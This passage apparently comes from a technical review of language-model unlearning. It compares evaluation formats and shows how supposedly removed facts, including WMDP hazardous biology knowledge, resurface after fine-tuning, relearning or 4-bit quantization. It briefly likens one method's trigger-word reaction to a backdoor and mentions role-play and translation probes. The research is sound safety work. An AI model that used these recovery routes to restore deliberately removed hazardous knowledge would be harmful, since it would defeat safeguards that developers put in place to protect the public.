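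No such reference exists for facts from a model's original training, but researchers could use a base rate instead, comparing how often the samples contain the true answer with how often they contain equally plausible false ones. If the true answer is "beekeeper" but "baker" and "dentist" come up just as often, the correct samples are probably guesses.

Reisizadeh and colleagues did not vary the length of the standard runs, but their own method, RULE, trains for longer. After an initial unlearning run, it samples 20 answers to each forget-set question, adds the correct ones to the forget set and trains for five more epochs, then repeats this twice. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered the score at 128 samples to 4.1 percent without reducing recall of the retained authors. The procedure took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial run. Because RULE adds both training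 time and new examples, the result does not show which of the two lowered the score. The final score is far below the reference's 62.2 percent, which suggests over-unlearning.

### Multiple choice and written answers

Multiple-choice tests make it easier to account for guessing, since a model that picks one of four answers at random is right 25 percent of the time on a single attempt. But with eight random picks, the chance of at least one correct answer is 90 percent, so a score that rises with repeated sampling is weak evidence of knowledge in this format.

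In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice and written answers for 12 unlearning methods. They applied the methods to hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, using the forget set and questions from the WMDP benchmark. In the multiple-choice test, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit. In the written test, the model generates text and a classifier checks whether it implies the correct answer. The written test is only partly open-ended, because the prompt lists the four options and gives two example answers in the same format.

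NPO and RMU have almost the same accuracy in the first test, 0.28 and 0.27, but their scores for written answers differ considerably. The logits help explain why. NPO pushed the logits of all four answer letters down to nearly equal values, far below those of meaningless tokens. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the fragment "@nate". RMU kept differences between the letters but changed their order. An accuracy near 25 percent can therefore come from a model that can no longer produce an answer.

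The results differ between three families of methods:

- Gradient difference, NPO and related methods generally appeared to remove the most in both formats. Fan and colleagues attribute much of this to damage, because the models also did poorly on written tasks such as mathematics and following instructions.
- RMU and related methods damaged writing less. RMU achieved the best overall balance in its family between removing the target and preserving other abilities.
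- Methods that teach the model to refuse removed the least according to the multiple-choice test. Their written answers varied much more, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, did best among them.

The multiple-choice result for the last family is low because a model trained to write "I don't know" cannot do so when it must choose from A to D, so the test can reveal knowledge that the refusal hides. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and tested models unlearned from Zephyr 7B. The NPO model chose it 94.2 percent of the time and the RMU model 62.5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the original model. NPO does not train on refusals, so a four-option test can also hide a preference for saying "I don't know" that nobody deliberately taught the model.

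The opposite happened in one of their examples, where the RMU model selected a wrong option but its written response contained part of the correct answer. Krishnan and colleagues found a similar gap between answering questions and completing biographies.

Fan and colleagues ran every method for 125 steps and had no retrained model for comparison. They tuned the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00005 but do not show how it affected the gap between the two formats. Their results therefore show that the formats disagree, but we can't tell from them whether a longer run would make the formats agree.

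### Reworded, reversed and indirect questions

A question's wording can also change while its format stays the same. *SAUL* (2026) rewords the TOFU question "What does Hsiao Yun-Hwa identify as in terms of gender?" as "How does Hsiao Yun-Hwa classify herself regarding gender?" The wording of an answer can change too. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), an answer after NPO had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.25 but still linked the author's themes to Taipei, as the correct answer does.

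*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested more distant variations of questions about real facts. Its benchmark, SUITE, covers 25 facts on each of four topics, one of which is the 1986 Challenger disaster. A *direct* question names the topic and asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A *reverse* question asks which space shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An *indirect* question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model must first work out which event is meant. Each question has 15 variants, ten paraphrases and five with a blank to fill in.

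A fact counts as known if the model reveals it in answer to any variant, so, as with repeated sampling, the model has many chances to guess it. If a model had a 2 percent chance of guessing correctly on each of 45 questions and the answers were independent, the fact would count as known about 60 percent of the time. Guessing is easiest on reverse questions, since only five space shuttles ever flew in space.

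In the first experiment, they unlearned the Challenger facts from Llama 3.2 3B using only direct questions, as an earlier benchmark did. They then repeated it with SUITE's training data, which adds reverse questions and more kinds of retained examples, such as questions about the shuttle's earlier flights and about unrelated things called Challenger. Neither training set contains indirect questions. The table shows the percentage of facts that remained after unlearning. PDU treats the balance between forgetting and retaining as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model towards a fixed reply, and JensUn++ is the new version by Peleg and colleagues.

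| Method | Direct training: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | SUITE training: direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
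| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing alone revealed little. Direct questions and their paraphrases together revealed no more than 16 percent of the facts after any unlearning method. Indirect questions revealed three more of the 25 facts after gradient difference, NPO and PDU, but 19 more after RMU.

The RMU model seems to have learned to react to the word "Challenger" itself. It produced gibberish on all ten harmless questions containing the word, such as one about the Dodge car, but gave plausible answers when "challenger" was lowercase. An indirect question doesn't contain the name, so it doesn't trigger this reaction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares unlearning to a backdoor, which fits this behavior.

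SUITE's training data reduced the number of facts the model still knew after every unlearning method except RMU, where the model still revealed all 25 when the three question types were combined. The improvement on reverse questions comes partly from direct practice, because the new data includes reverse questions in other wordings. The smaller improvement on indirect questions is better evidence that forgetting spread beyond the trained forms. The new data also reduced collateral damage in most cases. After gradient difference, accuracy on retained questions was 45.2 percent with the new data and 23.8 percent without it, compared with 51.1 percent before unlearning.

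When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another, JensUn++ left 3 percent of the facts known, compared with 14 percent for JensUn, 29 for NPO and 38 for gradient difference. Questions in French or Spanish, role-playing prompts and similar tricks raised these figures by at most 2 points. Peleg and colleagues report no retrained reference and no guess rate, so some of the facts that the other methods appear to have left could be guesses. This matters little for JensUn++, which left almost no correct answers.

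### Higher learning rates and other refusals

Peleg and colleagues varied the learning rate while keeping the number of epochs fixed, which changes the training budget, but they did not compare runs of different lengths. The next table shows results at the lowest and highest rates they tried for seven methods on the Challenger facts, using SUITE's training data. "Known" is the percentage of facts that at least one of the three question types revealed.

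| Method | Learning rates | Known | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0000003 → 0.000001 | 40 → 0 | 45.8 → 39.7 |
| JensUn | 0.000002 → 0.000008 | 96 → 4 | 49.5 → 47.2 |
| JensUn++ | 0.000001 → 0.000004 | 96 → 0 | 51.1 → 48.2 |
| NPO | 0.000005 → 0.00002 | 44 → 4 | 34.6 → 29.4 |
| PDU | 0.000001 → 0.000008 | 100 → 16 | 49.8 → 40.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.000007 → 0.00003 | 84 → 68 | 44.2 → 32.3 |
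| RMU | 0.00003 → 0.0003 | 96 → 76 | 50.5 → 18.8 |

For JensUn and JensUn++, the lowest budget was too small. JensUn++ fell from 96 percent to 4 percent when the rate doubled, with little loss of retained knowledge. For RMU, a tenfold increase still left 19 of the 25 facts known and lowered MMLU accuracy to 23.5 percent, about the level of guessing, so more training would not have fixed that run. SimNPO also left most of the facts known at every rate. Comparisons between methods are less certain because the baseline runs on this topic lasted 10 epochs and the standard runs 20, so JensUn++ may have trained for twice as long as the others.

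Comparing two versions of JensUn++ more clearly separates the effect of the training objective from that of the training budget. In one version, Peleg and colleagues trained the model to refuse only at the very start of its answer. The loss fell below 0.000001, so further steps on the same examples could have changed almost nothing, yet the model still revealed 40 percent of the facts in response to direct or indirect questions. In the full method, half of the training examples show the model the first few tokens of the correct answer and require it to switch to a refusal. At the same learning rate, this lowered the share of facts revealed to zero.

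## Facts that return after ordinary fine-tuning or compression

Residual knowledge, the target facts still in a model's weights after unlearning, can resurface when developers do either of two routine things: fine-tune the model for another purpose, or store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

### Instruction tuning after unlearning news articles

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, unlearned the MUSE news articles from Llama 2 7B using a slowly changing average of the model's own past weights as a reference. Each step lowers the forget loss while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to the reference's, then moves the reference slightly towards the model. The forget loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct next token. Its slope with respect to that token's logit is p, so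 when p is 0.99 the slope is 0.99, compared with 0.01 under gradient ascent.

Klochkov then fine-tuned the unlearned model on Magpie, a public collection of general instructions and answers that is unlikely to overlap with the news articles. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Test | Original | Retrained reference | After unlearning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on forgotten articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
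| Continuing forgotten articles word for word | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Questions on retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | – | 33.2 | 40.8 |

Klochkov concludes that the knowledge had remained in the weights. The rise in MMLU suggests that the tuning may instead have repaired a damaged ability to answer questions. Even in that case, the facts must have remained in the model, because repairing that ability can't bring out facts the model no longer has.

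A more serious possibility is that the score rose without any facts returning. Instruction tuning may lengthen answers, for example, and longer answers contain more of the right words by chance. Klochkov could have measured this effect by giving the retrained reference the same tuning, but did not. The questions on retained articles are a partial substitute, since they come from the same news source. The score on these questions rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 17.9 for the forgotten articles. It had little room to rise, because the unlearned model could still answer them almost as well as the original. A general loss of question-answering ability therefore doesn't explain the unlearned model's low score on the forgotten articles.

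To explain this result, a change of style alone would have to raise the score of a model without the facts from about 33 to 58. That is implausible, so the inference that the tuning recovered knowledge still holds, although the exact amount is uncertain. On a scale where the reference is 0 percent and the original is 100 percent, the model was at 23 percent before the tuning and 80 percent after it.

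The model recovered far less of the articles' wording. Other MUSE results also suggest that wording is easier to remove than facts, but the form of the new data may matter too. The data consisted of instructions and answers, which train a model more to answer questions than to continue news articles.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, allowed up to 1,000 unlearning steps for one method and 5,000 for the other. They found that about 100 steps of training on ordinary web text usually restored the test scores that unlearning had lowered.

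### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

Other experiments train the unlearned model on the forgotten facts themselves. Only the speed of learning, compared with that of a reference model retrained without those facts, shows whether anything survived unlearning. A high final score doesn't show this, because any model can learn that Ilse Varga's father was a beekeeper if it is trained on the sentence often enough. If the unlearned model gives the right answer after 10 steps and the reference needs 50, something left in the weights accounts for the 40-step difference. If the reference also needs 10, the fact is simply easy to learn.

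Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduced DareU in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. The method first trains a small classifier to recognise whose data an answer draws on. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the forget set. The researchers used several methods to unlearn 400 TOFU questions from Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned each resulting model on those questions again and plotted the gain in ROUGE-L recall.

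The models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training regained the answers quickly. DareU's model resisted better, but not as well as the retrained reference model.

Measuring the gain in recall makes some of these methods look worse than they are, because the models started from very different scores. Recall was 0.000 after gradient ascent, which had reduced every answer to gibberish, and 0.028 after refusal training. The reference scored 0.381 without any knowledge of the authors. A model that writes gibberish or refuses can therefore gain almost 0.4 by returning to fluent, plausible answers. The comparison between DareU and the reference is fairer because DareU's model started at 0.407, close to the reference's score. That model relearned faster than the reference, which is evidence that DareU also left some knowledge behind.

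### How rounding can undo a small change

*Quantization* reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight as one of a small number of values. Storage with N bits allows 2ᴺ values, which is 16 for 4-bit storage and 256 for 8-bit storage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rounding as

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

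where Δ is the distance between neighbouring stored values and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in a group that shares one scale.

Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.08 and 0.08. Storing them in 4 bits allows 16 evenly spaced values, which are 0.16/15, or about 0.0107, apart. (The formula divides by 16 instead and gives 0.0100, which hardly affects the result.) If an unlearning run moves a weight by 0.0005, the stored value changes only if the weight crosses a rounding boundary. The boundaries are also 0.0107 apart, so this happens to about 5 percent of evenly spread weights. The other 95 percent round to the same value as in the original model. In 8-bit storage, the gap is only about 0.0006, so the same move changes about 80 percent of the stored values.

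Short runs at low learning rates are the most exposed to this effect. The Harry Potter run could move each weight by at most about 0.00012. With the spread in the example, that would change at most about 1 percent of the 4-bit values and 19 percent of the 8-bit ones. The 62-step TOFU run could move each weight by at most about 0.0006, enough to change about 6 percent of the 4-bit values and nearly all of the 8-bit ones.

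Zhang and colleagues write that a weight must move by more than Δ for its quantized value to change. This is too strict, since a weight close to a rounding boundary can cross it with a tiny move. *QUAIL* (2026), a later paper on quantization-aware unlearning, states instead that a weight that moves by less than half of Δ has a significant chance of rounding to the same value as before.

Counting unchanged weights doesn't fully explain why facts return. The 5 percent of weights that change each move by a full 0.0107, so the average change across all weights is still about 0.0005. If the original changes all worked in the same direction, much of their effect could survive the rounding. More of that effect is lost when most weights in a group are small compared with the largest one. If the largest weight is 0.4, the formula gives a 4-bit spacing of 0.05, and every weight smaller than 0.025 rounds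 to zero both before and after the unlearning run. Miahi and Belilovsky's median weight sizes, 0.010 to 0.018, are below that limit.

The rounded models' behavior is therefore better evidence than the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned MUSE models at full precision and after 4-bit rounding. In the table, "retain loss" means ordinary training on the retain set, and "KL" means a Kullback-Leibler divergence penalty.

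| Model | News, forget questions: full | 4-bit | News, retain questions: full | 4-bit | Books, word for word: full | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
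| Gradient ascent + KL | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO + retain loss | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Rounding raised the reference's score on the forgotten news articles by only 2.9 points, so it doesn't make a model better at guessing the answers. After rounding, models trained with the four methods that include a retain term scored 77 to 96 percent of the way from the rounded reference to the rounded original. Their scores on retained articles also rose almost to the rounded original's level. Rounding had evidently reversed much of the unlearning run, including the damage to what the models were meant to retain.

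Zhang and colleagues report that unlearning methods with a retain term left an average of 21 percent of the target knowledge at full precision and 83 percent in 4-bit storage. Such percentages depend on the baseline. For gradient ascent with KL on the books, they report a rise from 13 to about 89 percent, which matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score of 75.6 divided by the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3. Dividing by the original model's full-precision score of 99.8 gives 76 percent, which is still a large recovery.

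Scores at 8-bit precision stayed close to those at full precision, as the worked example would suggest. For example, a model unlearned using gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 26.9 on the forgotten news articles, compared with 28.9 before rounding. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, brought back about as much of the forgotten material as simple 4-bit rounding did.

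### The layers that unlearning changes and those it leaves

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing unlearning methods mainly change a few of a model's layers, which it calls *cover layers*. These layers suppress the answer before it reaches the output, while the knowledge remains in the layers that unlearning hardly changed. Later training can then restore the answer by reversing the changes to the cover layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues take this account from *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) and do not measure the layer changes in their own paper.

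One test of recovery, from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2025), is to retrain an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then test it on the others. The clearest case is a set of randomly assigned birthdays, because learning one person's date can't teach the model anyone else's. A model without the knowledge should still score near 25 percent on the other birthdays, the rate expected from guessing.

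The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on these birthdays and on a second set of questions about years, along with the length of the unlearning run on the second set.

| Method | Birthdays: unlearned | Retrained on others | Years: unlearned | Retrained on others | Years: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 | 87.2 | 25.9 | 50.6 | 24 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 | 80.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 | 20 |
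| NPO | 71.3 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 67.7 | 16 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 88.5 | 24.2 | 68.3 | 9 |
| Training on wrong answers | 61.7 | 73.8 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 8 |
| Block reinsertion | 36.9 | 43.9 | 25.9 | 36.0 | 17 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 99.3 on birthdays and 63.2 on years. Gradient ascent lowered the birthday score to the level of guessing, but most of the dates returned after retraining that did not include them. The results on years are harder to interpret because several scores ended above the original 63.2. The retraining must therefore also have taught the model something useful for the test, such as its format.

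Block reinsertion is Guo and colleagues' own method, and they designed it to get past the cover layers. It starts with an ordinary gradient difference run. For each layer l, it then calculates what they call the knowledge density,

$$K_l = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}(x,y)\rVert_1,$$

which is the total size of the gradient of the ordinary training loss in that layer, averaged over the forget set. The program groups neighbouring layers into blocks and selects those with the highest density. It places each selected block in a copy of the original model, freezes all the other layers and repeats gradient difference. Since the frozen layers can't learn to hide the answer, the block itself has to change. The program then returns the block to the unlearned model.

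On Llama, block reinsertion made recovery much smaller than after plain gradient difference, as the cover-layer account predicts. But it gave no advantage on the birthdays with Zephyr 7B, where accuracy after retraining was 47.1%, compared with 46.5% for gradient difference. Results also depended heavily on the number of blocks formed and selected. Across 12 combinations of these numbers on the questions about years, accuracy after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0% with no clear pattern.

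The density measure also doesn't show where a model stores a fact. A large gradient means small changes in a layer would strongly affect the answer, which can be true even of a layer that only passes the information on. Guo and colleagues excluded the last two layers, where the density rose sharply, because they suspected those layers' role in producing the output caused the rise. A more direct test of the account on these models would be to swap single layers between the original and the unlearned model and check which swaps bring the facts back.

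### Whether a longer or stronger run lasts

A stronger run does help unlearning survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate from its usual peak of 0.00001 to between 0.00005 and 0.0002. To limit the damage, they trained only the parts of the model with the largest forget-loss gradients, at most about a tenth of all parts. If the usual run moves a weight by 0.0005, as in the worked example, a rate 5 to 20 times higher could change between 23 and 94 percent of the 4-bit values in those parts.

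The next table compares the standard and stronger runs on the Harry Potter books, all after 4-bit rounding.

| Method | Word for word: standard | Stronger | Forget questions: standard | Stronger | Retain questions: standard | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 17.9 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 4.8 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
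| NPO + retain loss | 66.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO + KL | 70.9 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

The wording that the stronger runs removed did not return after rounding, and all four scores were close to or below the rounded reference's 13.6. The results for facts were mixed. NPO with a retain loss scored almost the same as the rounded reference's 24.1. NPO with KL scored 36.9, within 0.1 of the rounded original's 36.8. It had already scored 37.8 before rounding, so the stronger run had left more knowledge than the standard one and there was little for rounding to restore.

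Changing the learning rate and the choice of trained parts lowered the score on retained questions under every method. Gradient ascent with a retain loss resisted rounding best on the forget questions, but at full precision its score on a test of truthful answers fell to 0.2, compared with 35.1 after the standard run, and its score on general trivia fell from 6.7 to 0.0. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the results are very sensitive to the settings. Because they made both changes together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

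A longer unlearning run can move the weights a long way, but that doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. In the earlier simplified calculation, ordinary training on a fact reverses the path of gradient ascent. Raising the probability of "beekeeper" from 0.01 to 0.50 takes 5.6 units. If a longer unlearning run takes another 4.6 units to lower the probability to 0.0001, relearning takes 4.6 units more, for a total of 10.2. A model that never knew the fact might start at 0.001 and need 7.9. A longer run can thus make direct relearning slower than first-time learning just by making one word very improbable, even if other traces of the fact remain. Slow relearning is better evidence of removal when the unlearned model and the model that never knew the fact start from similar probabilities.

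In Guo and colleagues' runs on the questions about years, what each run changed seems to have mattered more for lasting forgetting than how long it trained. Gradient difference trained for three minutes longer than block reinsertion, but its score recovered to 68.3, compared with 36.0 for block reinsertion. RMU trained for less than half as long as gradient difference and recovered to the same score. Minutes are only a rough measure of how much training each run did.

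In DareU, by contrast, the most durable of these methods was also one of the slowest. It took 471 seconds on TOFU, compared with 31 for gradient ascent, 137 for NPO and 254 for refusal training. Retraining took 1,224 seconds. The methods also used different objectives, so the extra time may not explain why the facts returned more slowly.

Two of the studies lengthened a run without changing the method, but neither compared recovery across the different lengths. When Lu and colleagues ran DareU for one, two and three epochs, recall on the forget set was 0.407, 0.323 and 0.274, while recall on retained data fell only from 0.797 to 0.784. Forget-set recall was below the reference's 0.381 after the second and third epochs, but Lu and colleagues tested relearning only on the standard run.

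Klochkov extended the mean-teacher run from 4 epochs to an average of 5.7, or from 400 to about 570 steps. The score on forgotten articles fell from 40.0 to 24.8, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 31.0 to 19.5, below random guessing. Klochkov attributes the instruction-tuning result to the longer run. However, the scores before tuning, 40.2 and 33.2, are close to the shorter run's, so the result probably doesn't show how much tuning would restore after the longer run.

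To measure the effect of an unlearning run's length, researchers could save checkpoints at several points in one run, give each checkpoint and the retrained reference model the same further training, and record collateral damage before and after that training.

*Distillation* after unlearning is an alternative that takes more compute but doesn't rely on changing the old weights far enough. A developer first trains the original model to unlearn the facts, then trains a new model, called the student, from fresh weights to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on a large amount of general text. Because the student learns only from those predictions, it can't pick up a fact that the old weights still contain but the predictions don't show.

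The first unlearning run still has to remove the fact thoroughly. If the unlearned model gives "beekeeper" a probability of 0.02 where a model without the fact would give 0.001, the student can learn that difference. The student must also start from fresh weights. In one of Klochkov's comparison runs, the original Llama 2 model learned to imitate a much smaller model's predictions on the forgotten articles. After about 730 steps, the longest run with the AdamW optimizer, it scored 64.4 on questions about those articles, compared with 64.2 before.

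A student of the same size must learn nearly everything else from scratch, so training it can take almost as much compute as full retraining. A smaller student needs less compute but will usually be less capable. Comparing the student's relearning speed with that of a model of the same size trained without the forget set would show whether the extra compute had made the removal last.
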